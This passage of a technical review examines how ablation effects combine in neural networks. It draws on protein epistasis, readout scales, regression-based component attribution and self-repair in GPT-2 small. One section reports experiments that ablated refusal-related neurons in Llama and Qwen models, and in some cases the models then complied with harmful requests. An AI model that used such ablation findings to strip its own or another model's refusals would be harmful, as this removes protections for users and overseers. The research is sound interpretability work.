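Here s is the sum of the separate effects, y is the measured property, and L and U are the lower and upper limits of y. Near either limit the curve is almost flat, so a mutation that changes s by its usual amount hardly changes y. A researcher who ignores the curve will see the mutation's effect on y vary from one variant to another and infer many interactions.

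Park and colleagues reanalyzed 20 datasets and tested their models on held-out variants. A model with only separate effects explained a median of 59 percent of the variation without the curve and 92 percent with it. Allowing pairwise interactions as well raised that to 96 percent. The most extreme dataset covered 65,536 variants of an antibody. About 99.9 percent of them were at the lower limit for binding to an influenza B protein, and adding the curve raised the variation explained by separate effects from 1 to 97 percent.

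Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, objected that a curve can hide real interactions. An antibody may need several contacts at once to bind, so mutations that have no effect alone may together make it bind. A fitted curve would then assign each mutation a strong separate effect in a range where binding is too weak to measure. They also simulated a protein with additive effects, four pairwise interactions and no curve. Fitting an additive model to these data left a bend that is easy to mistake for a global curve.

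Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *On the Analysis of Protein Genetic Architecture*, replied that variants also pile up at the lower limit if many mutations impair the protein. The curve had improved the fit in 17 of the 20 datasets. In a simulation with only three-way interactions and a curve, their method had correctly attributed nothing to the effects of single mutations or pairs.

The antibody data are weak evidence about effects below the detection limit. Only about 65 variants bound measurably, and for the rest we know only that binding was too weak to detect. The good fit shows that a sum with a threshold describes the data compactly, but it doesn't establish that each mutation has a separate effect that the experiment could not measure.

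Other work suggests that nonlinear scales explain many apparent interactions, but not all. *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* found nonlinear scales in five of seven datasets, and interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven after correction. In *Importance of higher-order epistasis in protein sequence-function relationships*, Sethi and Zou examined ten datasets, some covering whole proteins. Higher-order interactions often contributed modestly overall but mattered for predicting variants unlike those in the training data. One reviewer questioned whether the single S-shaped curve in their model was enough to separate global epistasis from specific interactions.

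Dupic and colleagues also point out that strong interactions can explain little of the total variation. Park and colleagues attribute the apparent strength of such interactions in the original analyses to a flaw in the statistical method. Whoever is right about these proteins, a model that predicts most combinations well could still fail on the particular set of components someone wants to remove.

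### The same ablations in four readouts

A language model's last step applies a known curve of this kind, the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. Suppose only two answers are plausible, and the wrong one has a logit of 0 and the right one a logit of m. The right answer then has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), which is the same S-shaped curve that Park and colleagues used.

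Suppose that ablating component A or B alone lowers m by 2 and ablating both lowers it by 4, so the effects add exactly in logits. The table shows the damage in four readouts on two prompts, one where the intact model has m = 3 and one where it has m = 1. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, and accuracy is 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

| Readout | m = 3: each alone | m = 3: both | m = 3: I | m = 1: each alone | m = 1: both | m = 1: I |
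|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.22 | 0.68 | +0.24 | 0.46 | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Loss | 0.26 | 1.26 | +0.74 | 1.00 | 2.74 | +0.74 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

On the first prompt, the probability of the right answer falls from 0.95 to 0.73 after either ablation and to 0.27 after both. The first ablation acts on the flat top of the probability curve and the second on its steep middle, so the second lowers the probability more. On the second prompt, the first ablation acts on the steep part and the second on the flattening bottom, so the interaction changes sign. Loss hardly changes while the model is confident in the right answer, then rises almost linearly as the model becomes more wrong, so both pairs look superadditive when measured by loss.

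Accuracy is the most misleading scale here. A and B seem to back each other up on the first prompt and to be steps in one chain on the second, although their effects add in both cases. Averaging over many prompts does not solve the problem. If these ablations have the same effect on every prompt, the interaction in accuracy is the share of prompts with m between 2 and 4, minus the share with m between 0 and 2, so it depends entirely on how confident the intact model was. For the same reason, a skill measured by accuracy can seem to vanish suddenly during unlearning while the logits behind it decline steadily.

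These examples favor the logit difference as a starting point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* argues that it is the more natural unit because it is mostly linear in the residual stream, whereas a component's effect on probability depends on the baseline. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also prefers the fractional drop in logit difference to a count of changed answers. However, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that components contribute additively to logits only if no normalization step comes before the output, and most transformers have one.

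Researchers also use KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole probability distribution has moved. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes it as a reasonable measure of an intervention's effect, but it is a poor scale for testing additivity. For small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in logits. If two ablations shift the logits equally in the same direction, doing both therefore produces four times the divergence of one, which is twice the sum of their separate divergences. If they shift the logits in opposite directions, the shifts can cancel out.

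### Floors and replacement values

A readout with a floor limits how much damage an experiment can record. Suppose a model scores 85 percent on questions with four options, where guessing scores 25 percent. If ablating either of two components lowers the score by 40 points, the additive model predicts that ablating both will lower it by 80, but a model reduced to guessing loses only 60. The interaction will be −20 even if the components work independently. Probabilities have the same problem near zero, where *Answer, Assemble, Ace* warns that an answer the model has actively suppressed can become indistinguishable from an ordinary unlikely one.

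Dupic and colleagues recommend checking that measurements lie within the range an experiment can register before fitting a curve to them. If some fall outside it, they suggest a statistical model that treats a reading at the bottom of that range as "this low or lower". Ablation studies could do the same, or use easier questions and weaker ablations to keep readings above the bottom of the range.

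The value that replaces an ablated component also affects the result, but unlike the choice of readout, it changes the network's state rather than the scale on which that state is measured. Rescaling the results therefore can't undo its effect.

A harsher replacement also moves the readout further along its curve. If each ablation in the table lowered m by 0.5 instead of 2, the interaction in probability on the first prompt would be about +0.01 instead of +0.24. Almost any smooth readout is nearly additive when the changes are small enough. This may partly explain why the interaction in DNABERT-2 nearly vanished under partial suppression.

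The result can depend on both the readout and the method of intervention. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares these choices in GPT-2 XL. When the researchers corrupted the prompt by swapping tokens, the relative importance of the subject's last token was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they added random noise instead, the figures were 1.74 and 0.77.

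### Which interactions can a rescaling remove?

A monotonic rescaling replaces every reading y with a new value φ(y) that rises whenever y rises. It can stretch or compress differences but can't change the order of the readings. Turning probability into loss is one example, apart from the reversal of direction. Let y₀ be the intact reading, with higher values better, and let y(A), y(B) and y(AB) be the readings after the ablations. The effects add on the new scale if

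φ(y₀) + φ(y(AB)) = φ(y(A)) + φ(y(B)).

If each ablation does harm alone, and ablating both does more harm than ablating either one, then some rescaling satisfies this equation. The readings y(A) and y(B) lie between the reading with neither component ablated and the reading with both ablated, so one can stretch the scale until the sums match. Geneticists call this kind of interaction magnitude epistasis. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) defines it as a departure from additivity in which each mutation's effect keeps its sign.

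Other interactions survive every monotonic rescaling:

- **A change of sign.** Suppose the intact reading is 3, ablating A lowers it to 1, ablating B lowers it to 2, and ablating both gives 1.5. Ablating B does harm in the intact network but helps once A is gone. Any rescaling preserves both facts. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) calls this simple sign epistasis if one effect changes sign and reciprocal sign epistasis if both do.
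- **Two harmless removals that are jointly harmful.** If y(A) and y(B) both equal y₀, the equation requires φ(y(AB)) = φ(y₀). But y(AB) is lower than y₀, so no monotonic rescaling can satisfy it.
- **Complete masking.** If either ablation alone does all the damage that both do together, the left side of the equation is always larger than the right.

Switching to a more informative readout can still remove an interaction that no rescaling can. On the first prompt in the table, removing A or B alone leaves accuracy unchanged, but removing both lowers it. Their effects on the logit difference are equal and additive, because the logit difference distinguishes m = 3 from m = 1, while accuracy counts both as correct. Ranking components by their effect on accuracy would therefore miss A and B. Ranking them by their effect on the logit difference would find both, and adding those effects before converting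 to a probability would correctly predict 0.27. But if A and B were each a full backup for the other, both rankings would miss them.

A change of sign doesn't prove that components interact at every level of the system, because additive effects on a trait can change sign when the measured outcome rises and then falls as the trait increases. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) describes a trait with an optimum. A mutation that increases the trait helps an organism below the optimum but harms one at or above it, even if mutations have additive effects on the trait. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) calls interactions "network epistasis" if no function of the measured fitness can make them additive.

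With three or more components, a single rescaling has to work for every combination, which is much harder. Three components give eight possible states, which can be ranked from best to worst in 40,320 ways. *Sign Epistasis and the Geometry of Interactions* (2018) reports that only 384 of these rankings have no sign changes, and only 96 are compatible with additive effects. So even when no effect changes sign, the ranking alone can rule out an additive scale.

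A report of an interaction between two components should give all four measurements (intact, each ablation alone, and both together), the replacement value, and any floor or ceiling. It should include both the logit difference and the measure that matters in practice, such as accuracy on dangerous questions. If a monotonic rescaling could remove the interaction, the report should name the scale on which the interaction holds. A claim that no such rescaling could remove it requires a sign change, complete masking, or harm from jointly removing two components that are harmless to remove alone, and the effect must be larger than the measurement error. In the last case, each single effect should also be close to zero in logits, because an ablation can reduce the logit difference without changing accuracy.

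## How well does adding up effects predict the loss of many components?

An additive model gives each component a number and predicts the damage from ablating a set of components by adding their numbers. Researchers get these numbers in two ways. The summed model uses the damage from ablating each component alone. For the fitted model, researchers ablate many random sets of components, record the damage each time, and find the numbers whose sums come closest to the results. The two models can assign very different numbers to the same component.

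### What a fitted coefficient measures

Suppose that on every trial the experimenter ablates each component with probability p, independently of the others. Let zᵢ be 1 if component i is ablated and 0 if it is intact. The fitted model is

D(S) ≈ b + the sum of dᵢzᵢ over all components,

and linear regression chooses the b and dᵢ that minimize the average squared error. Because the ablations are independent, each coefficient can be worked out separately, as the covariance of zᵢ with the damage divided by the variance of zᵢ. The covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average damage between trials with i ablated and trials with i intact. The variance is p(1 − p), which cancels, leaving

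dᵢ = average damage with i ablated − average damage with i intact.

The other components are missing equally often in both groups of trials. The coefficient is therefore the effect of losing component i, averaged over random absences of the others. When p is close to zero, the others are almost always present, and the coefficient approaches the damage from ablating i alone. As p rises, the coefficient measures the component's importance in an increasingly damaged network.

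In the earlier toy pair, where either component suffices, the summed model predicts a joint damage of 0, but the true damage is 1. If p is 10 percent, losing A matters only in the 10 percent of trials where B is also missing, and the same holds for losing B, so both coefficients are 0.1. The average damage over all trials is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and for the model to match it, the intercept b must be 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.01 = −0.01. The predicted damage for the joint ablation is then −0.01 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, about a fifth of the true damage.

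The model also explains little of the variation between trials. The damage is 1 in 1 percent of trials and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. Each coefficient accounts for 0.1² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009 of that variance, so the two together explain 0.0018 / 0.0099, or about 18 percent of it.

The same calculation gives the following results for other ablation rates and for the toy pair in which both components are needed. The true joint damage is 1 in every case.

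| Ablation rate | Either suffices: coefficient | Predicted joint damage | Variance explained | Both needed: coefficient | Predicted joint damage | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.99 | 1.98 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 18% | 0.90 | 1.81 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 67% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 67% |

When each component is removed independently with 10 percent probability, the fitted model explains 95 percent of the variance for the pair in which both are needed, but it overestimates the damage from removing both by 81 percent. Exactly one component is missing in 18 percent of trials and both are missing in only 1 percent, so the fit mostly reflects single losses. A model can therefore fit random removals well and still have a large error on the specific set of interest.

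Redundancy among more components is even harder to detect. If any one of three components suffices, losing one matters only when the other two are missing. When each component is removed 10 percent of the time, each coefficient is 0.01, and the additive model explains less than 3 percent of the variance.

### Fitting coefficients to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ran the original test of the fitted model in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They called their method COAR, for "component attribution via regression", and applied it to three image classifiers. Two were convolutional networks (ResNets), whose components were filters that each scan an image for one pattern. The third was a vision transformer, whose components were rows of weights. They later added two language models.

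| Model and data | Components | Share ablated per trial | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (small images) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (photographs) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 200,000 |
| GPT-2, TinyStories (children's stories) | 64,512 weight rows | 2.5% | 200,000 |
| Phi-2, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 55,552 blocks of 10 rows | 2.5% | 100,000 |

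In each trial, they zeroed the weights of a random subset of components and recorded the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. They fit a separate regression for each image, story or question, so a filter could matter for one image and not for another.

They then drew new random sets and computed the correlation between the predicted and measured margins. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and measurements fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in the measurements that the predictions can explain once they are shifted and scaled to fit best. The squared values below are approximate because they are calculated from average correlations.

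| Model | Additive model | Share ablated in the test | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Fitted | 10 / 12.5 / 15% | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.68 | 55 / 49 / 46% |
| ResNet-50 | Fitted | 5% | 0.65 | 42% |
| ResNet-50 | Summed | 5% | 0.34 | 12% |
| GPT-2 | Fitted | 1 / 2.5 / 5% | 0.89 / 0.85 / 0.83 | 79 / 72 / 69% |
| Phi-2 | Fitted | 1 / 2.5 / 5% | 0.66 / 0.66 / 0.58 | 44 / 44 / 34% |

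In ResNet-50, the summed model explained about 12 percent of the variance and the fitted model about 42 percent. Both models add up one number per filter, so much of the summed model's error came from using effects measured in an intact network to predict what happens in a network missing 1,136 filters. The fitted model still left more than half of the variance unexplained.

Some of that remainder comes from imprecise estimates rather than interaction. The ResNet-50 regression estimated 22,720 coefficients from 100,000 trials, and the Phi-2 regression had fewer than two trials per coefficient. With unlimited trials, the fitted model would do somewhat better than the table shows. The improvement may be modest, since using a fifth as many trials on CIFAR-10 lowered the correlation only from 0.7 to 0.65.

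Correlation is also a lenient measure, since a model that always predicted exactly half of the true damage would have a correlation of 1. The experiment could not have determined the overall level of the coefficients, because every training set for a given model had the same size. Adding the same amount to every coefficient and adjusting b to compensate would leave all predictions for sets of that size unchanged. The results therefore show how well the model predicts which of two equally large sets will do more damage, but are weaker evidence about how much damage either set will do.

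GPT-2's high scores may be partly due to how its output was measured. Shah and colleagues averaged its margin over every token in a story, while Phi-2 gave a single yes-or-no answer. An average over many predictions is likely to vary more smoothly than one answer.

The decline as the ablated share rises is expected from the derivation, because a coefficient fitted at one ablation rate averages over the wrong contexts for another. Shah and colleagues confirmed this by fitting coefficients for ResNet-50 at two rates. Those from 5 percent ablations predicted the effects of small ablations better, and those from 10 percent ablations predicted the effects of large ones better.

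They had also chosen what share of components to ablate so that the networks would keep working. Ablating 15 percent greatly reduced the accuracy of the ResNets, though not of the vision transformer. When they halved the output of ResNet-18's filters instead of removing it, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares between 1 and 40 percent. This fits the earlier point that almost any smooth readout is nearly additive for small changes. The best scores therefore come from milder interventions than most attempts to remove a capability would require.

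### Tests on larger language models

Later work on larger models rarely reports the same correlation, but several studies test how useful an additive model is. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared an additive regression with a model that allows interactions. Their method fits a series of small decision trees to the results of random removals and extracts the important interactions from the trees. They applied both methods to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on a broad knowledge test. They could remove more heads using the interaction model than using the additive one, and interactions between heads in the same layer became more significant in deeper layers.

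A separate experiment removed parts of the input, such as words or sentences, instead of parts of the network. The additive model stopped improving with more trials, while the interaction model continued to improve. More data could not close that gap because the additive model cannot represent interactions. The experiment tested only inputs, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for components.

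An additive model can still be useful for choosing what to delete. *Everybody Prune Now* (2024) describes a method for shrinking a language model by removing whole modules. When LLaMA-2 7B was cut by half, using regression to estimate each module's importance gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 61.6, against 146.6 without regression. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the model pruned with regression gained less speed (1.77 times against 2.06). Retraining removed most of the difference, bringing the perplexities to 9.15 and 9.68 respectively. Pruning is also easier than removing a capability in one respect, because it targets components whose loss does little harm and so can succeed without an accurate estimate of the harm from losing the important ones.

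Results for deliberately chosen components are much less regular. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating the six highest-priority heads together was strongly subadditive, with only 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed effect of ablating them separately. For the top ten heads, the effect was nearly additive for one type of sycophancy, with a ratio of 0.96, and superadditive for two others, with ratios between 1.27 and 1.48.

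The study attributes a ratio below 1 to the six heads compensating for each other when all of them are ablated, but an ablated head cannot compensate for anything. Overlapping effects are a more natural explanation. The study also measures ablation effects by KL divergence, which is a poor scale for testing additivity. The ratios are a good reason not to extrapolate from six heads to ten, but they don't identify the mechanism.

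### Do the most important neurons interact?

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) tested whether effects add up across neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests. They measured the average logit of words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus the average logit of words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They ranked MLP neurons by how strongly each one's output pushes this difference up or down, multiplied by how much its activity changes when they scramble the spelling of the harmful words.

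In one test on 16 prompts, they ablated pairs of high-ranking neurons in different layers, 184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. For each prompt, they added up the pairwise interactions and compared the total with how far the single-neuron predictions fell short. The correlation was 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen. They concluded that the interactions were noisy and did not add up to a consistent correction, and took this as support for using the additive ranking as a first approximation.

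A low correlation means that pairwise interactions don't explain the shortfall. The shortfall remains, and the interactions could still be large, so this result doesn't show that behavior is additive. The evidence is also weak, because with only sixteen prompts, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6.

A second test measured the size of the interactions, as a fraction of the joint effect, for 105 pairs of neurons in each of four models. In Qwen3-4B the average was about 2 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about 6 percent for neurons in the same layer and 26 percent for neurons in different layers. This difference makes sense because an earlier neuron can change the input to a later one, while neurons in the same layer receive the same input and cannot affect one another's activity. In the other two models, the effects of individual neurons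 were too small to distinguish from noise.

For Qwen3-4B, the average includes only pairs in which at least one neuron had a clear effect on its own. This filter is a reasonable way to avoid dividing noise by noise, but it excludes any pair in which each neuron fully compensates for the loss of the other. The test therefore provides little evidence about the kind of interaction that matters most for removing a capability. Liu and colleagues warn that it cannot rule out interactions in circuits where the individual effects are too small to measure.

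They also predicted the effect of ablating many neurons at once. Instead of using the summed or fitted model, they multiplied each neuron's activity in the intact network by its direct influence on the refusal gap and added the products. In Qwen3-4B, the predictions were off by 3.7 percent for the top 50 neurons and 8.6 percent for the top 1,000. In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured effect exceeded the prediction by 11 percent for the top 50, 22 percent for the top 200 and 37 percent for the top 1,000.

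Even if we can predict the refusal gap accurately, we can't infer from it what the model will do. Ablating the top 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the form of its answer to 80 percent of 520 harmful requests, often from "I'm unable to assist" to a warning that the act is illegal. The ablation removed a standard way of refusing, but only three answers counted as harmful compliance, and all three included disclaimers.

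Another experiment gives the clearest evidence against additivity of behavior. Liu and colleagues found a separate set of neurons for each of the first four tokens of a refusal ("I", "can", "'t", "provide"), then ablated the sets separately and together. They counted how many of 16 harmful requests each model then complied with:

| Neurons ablated | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| First token's set | 0 | 6 |
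| Second token's set | 0 | 1 |
| Third token's set | 14 | 1 |
| Fourth token's set | 0 | 0 |
| All four sets | 1 | 15 |

In Qwen the separate effects add up to 8, but the joint ablation produced 15. In Llama they add up to 14, but the joint ablation produced 1, so ablating the other three sets undid nearly all of the effect of ablating the third set. The numbers of prompts are small, but these gaps are too large to be explained by rounding or a slightly curved scale. The experiments support additivity as an approximation for a logit-based readout in some models and as a way to rank neurons, but not for the behavior itself.

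### Predicting the effect of changing two genes

Biologists face a similar problem when they predict the effects of gene perturbations, and there too a simple sum has proved hard to beat. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models, with simple formulas. Foundation models learn general patterns from data on millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a particular task.

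The data came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of human leukemia cells, then measured the activity of 19,264 genes. The deep models were trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The researchers repeated this with five random splits. The additive formula, which is the biological equivalent of the summed model, used no data on pairs. It took the change that each gene in a pair caused alone, on a logarithmic scale, and added the two.

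All seven deep models had substantially larger errors than the additive formula. The earlier papers introducing scGPT and scFoundation, two of the foundation models, had given the opposite impression. They presented the models as able to predict the effects of genetic changes, and both included comparisons with a linear model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that some of those comparisons were too easy. For example, the linear model in the scGPT paper appears to have predicted no change whenever it was given a gene absent from its training data.

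Genes can interact even when the additive formula predicts well on average. The researchers measured how each of 1,000 readout genes responded to each pair, and found interactions in 5,035 of 124,000 combinations, or about 4 percent. By definition, the additive formula misses all of them. It still had a lower average error than the deep models because the other 96 percent of combinations dominate that average. The deep models could in principle have predicted the interactions, but none found them better than a formula that always predicts no change.

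Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple baseline that outperforms the best deep models. *Systema* covers ten datasets and finds that simple averages perform about as well as three established models. For a pair of genes, its baseline averages the two single-gene results, which gives half the change from normal cells that the additive formula predicts. If a baseline that halves the additive prediction can also match the deep models, then matching them is weak evidence that effects add.

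The ranking may also depend on how the predictions are scored. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models do better on some measures in more recent benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". This doesn't change the narrower finding that a model with no interactions can have the lowest average error in a system with thousands of them.

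### From random sets to a chosen set

Someone removing a capability chooses which components to ablate, and an additive model that predicts random ablations very well can still be far off for the chosen set. Imagine a network with 100 components that each add 0.1 to the damage when ablated, plus two more components where losing either one alone does no damage but losing both does damage of 1. At a 10 percent ablation rate, an additive model fitted to random ablations explains 92 percent of the variance, a correlation of 0.96, which is higher than any in Shah and colleagues' tests. But it predicts only 0.2 more damage from ablating the pair than from ablating nothing, when the real difference is 1.

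Random sets of components seldom contain the combinations that matter. Shah and colleagues used their coefficients to pick eight ResNet-50 filters whose removal made the network forget a class of images. A random 5 percent of the filters would include all eight about once in 26 billion draws, so the random trials contain almost no direct information about removing them together. The prediction for that removal relies on assuming that the effects add.

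If networks resemble yeast in this respect, a chosen set will also contain more interactions than a random one, because its components serve the same capability. Choosing the components with the highest estimated coefficients adds another error, because some of them rank high partly by chance. Their real joint effect will therefore tend to be smaller than the sum of those estimates, unless superadditive interactions make up the difference.

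The fitted model is still better than single ablations for finding candidates, because it gives each member of the redundant pair a coefficient of 0.1, the same as the ordinary components, whereas single ablations give it 0. This would help researchers notice components that back each other up, as some heads in GPT-2 small do. But the advantage depends on the ablation rate. At 1 percent, the coefficient for each member of the pair falls to 0.01, and at high rates the network may work too poorly for researchers to learn much about the intact one.

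High accuracy on random sets is therefore good evidence that adding up effects will work for other random sets of similar size, ablated and measured in the same way. For a deliberately chosen set, the experimenter still has to check the predicted sum by ablating the whole set, which takes one more ablation on the same prompts. If the measured damage is far from the sum, the experimenter can ablate subsets to find which components interact. Ablating the same number of random components from the same layers would also show how much of the damage comes from the choice of components rather than the number removed.

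## Why does removing one component change what the others do?

After an ablation, every later component receives a different input and may produce a different output. When these changes make up for part of the loss, researchers call it self-repair. The changes can also add to the loss, if a later component needed what the ablated one supplied. Both happen in the best-studied example, the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. (A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task.)

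### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how the model finishes a sentence that first sends Mary and John to a store and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 prompts of this kind, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. A simple rule gives the answer: list the names, drop any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together follow this rule:

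- Nine heads detect repetition. They pass on the information that "John" has appeared before, and where.
- Four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last word of the prompt, where it steers the next group of heads away from John.
- Three name-mover heads attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy that name, which raises its logit.
- Two negative name-mover heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid large losses when it is wrong.
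- Eight backup name-mover heads take over some of the copying when the name movers are gone.

Wang and colleagues found the backups unexpectedly while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that mention three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then looked for the heads with the most direct influence on the answer in the ablated model and labeled the top eight as backups. Four of these behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two mostly attend to "John".

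### Eleven heads, ablated separately and together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the damages from ablating components combine. It used zero ablation and a single sentence template, and the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
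| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Ablating a random set of the same number of heads had a roughly additive effect, so the excess comes from which heads were ablated, not how many. Within each group, the effects are slightly subadditive. The superadditivity comes from the interaction between the groups, which is the effect of ablating both minus the effects of ablating each alone (1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72).

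The single damages are a poor guide to what the name movers do in the intact model. They average 0.10 per head, or about 4 percent of the logit difference. Yet a logit is a sum of direct contributions, one from each component, and the name movers contribute almost as much as the whole logit difference. Gong and colleagues measured the contributions before and after ablating the name movers:

| Source | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
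|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

MLPs and the token vector supply the small remainder. Other components offset almost all of the 2.52 loss, but the documented backups provide less than half of that offset. Heads that nobody had labeled as backups provide slightly more than the documented ones do. This second group includes the two negative name movers, which may explain why its contribution starts below zero.

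In the geneticists' terms, the backup heads are partly passive and partly active. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57 more than ablating the name movers alone. Ablating the backups instead of freezing them lowers it by 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02. Roughly 0.57 of that is the backups' response to losing the name movers, and the other 0.45 is what they already contributed in the intact model.

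The backup heads respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues shrank the name movers' outputs in steps of 25 percent, the average damage from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. For random heads it did not rise.

Removing either group alone does harm, and removing both does more, so a monotonic rescaling of the logit difference could in principle eliminate the interaction between the two groups. But the freezing test shows that the backups' outputs change, and rescaling would not affect that.

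### What happens downstream of an ablation

At least five mechanisms make the effect of one component depend on another. Only one of them involves a component taking over the function of one that was removed.

Backup heads contribute more when certain other heads are removed. Head 10.6 (layer 10, head 6, counting from zero) attends strongly to "Mary" in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, it added 0.21.

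Normalization can produce self-repair even if no later head or neuron responds. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the network usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the change in the right answer's logit when nothing else responds:

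change = (S/S′ − 1) × L + (S/S′) × d

Here L is the original logit, d is the change in the head's direct contribution, and S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose L is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50 because the 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

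The amount of rescaling depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda looked at one head of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct contribution was largest. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. They estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution across models, but they consider this figure only a rough indication.

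Rescaling matters less when the readout is a logit difference. A difference of 2.57 gains only about 0.05 from the same 2 percent change. Gong and colleagues also repeated their backup measurements with the divisors fixed at their values in the intact model. The effect of ablating a backup still grew after the name movers were removed, by about 81 percent as much as when the divisors could change, so rescaling explains only a small part of the growth.

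Some later neurons partly cancel what earlier components write, which Rushing and Nanda call erasure. Suppose that head P adds x to a logit and neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating P removes both terms, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Nothing has replaced P, although the smaller drop looks like 70 percent repair. Ablating P alone does 0.3x of damage, ablating N alone does −0.7x (an improvement), and ablating both does 0.3x. The interaction is therefore I = 0.3x − 0.3x + 0.7x = +0.7x, which shows that a pair can be superadditive without being redundant.

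Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this compensation. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer offset at least 10 percent of the head's direct contribution in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. But the neurons that respond vary from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 percent of tokens. A list of erasing neurons from one set of prompts may therefore be of little use on another.

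Attention heads can suppress a signal in the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the negative name mover 10.7 in the intact GPT-2 small raises the logit difference by 1.25. With S-inhibition head 8.6 removed, 10.7 has less to suppress, and ablating it raises the logit difference by only 0.62. With the three name movers removed, ablating it lowers the logit difference by 0.27. Because the effect changes sign, no monotonic rescaling can remove this interaction.

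Serial dependence has the opposite effect, because ablating an earlier head deprives a later one of information it needs. Ablating the repetition-detecting head 5.5 alone causes damage of 1.08, and ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 alone causes 1.21. Ablating both causes about 1.79, which is 0.50 less than the sum. Without head 5.5's signal that John appeared twice, head 8.6 has less information to pass on. This interaction was the largest of the 36 negative ones that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured between S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them.

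### How much do other networks repair?

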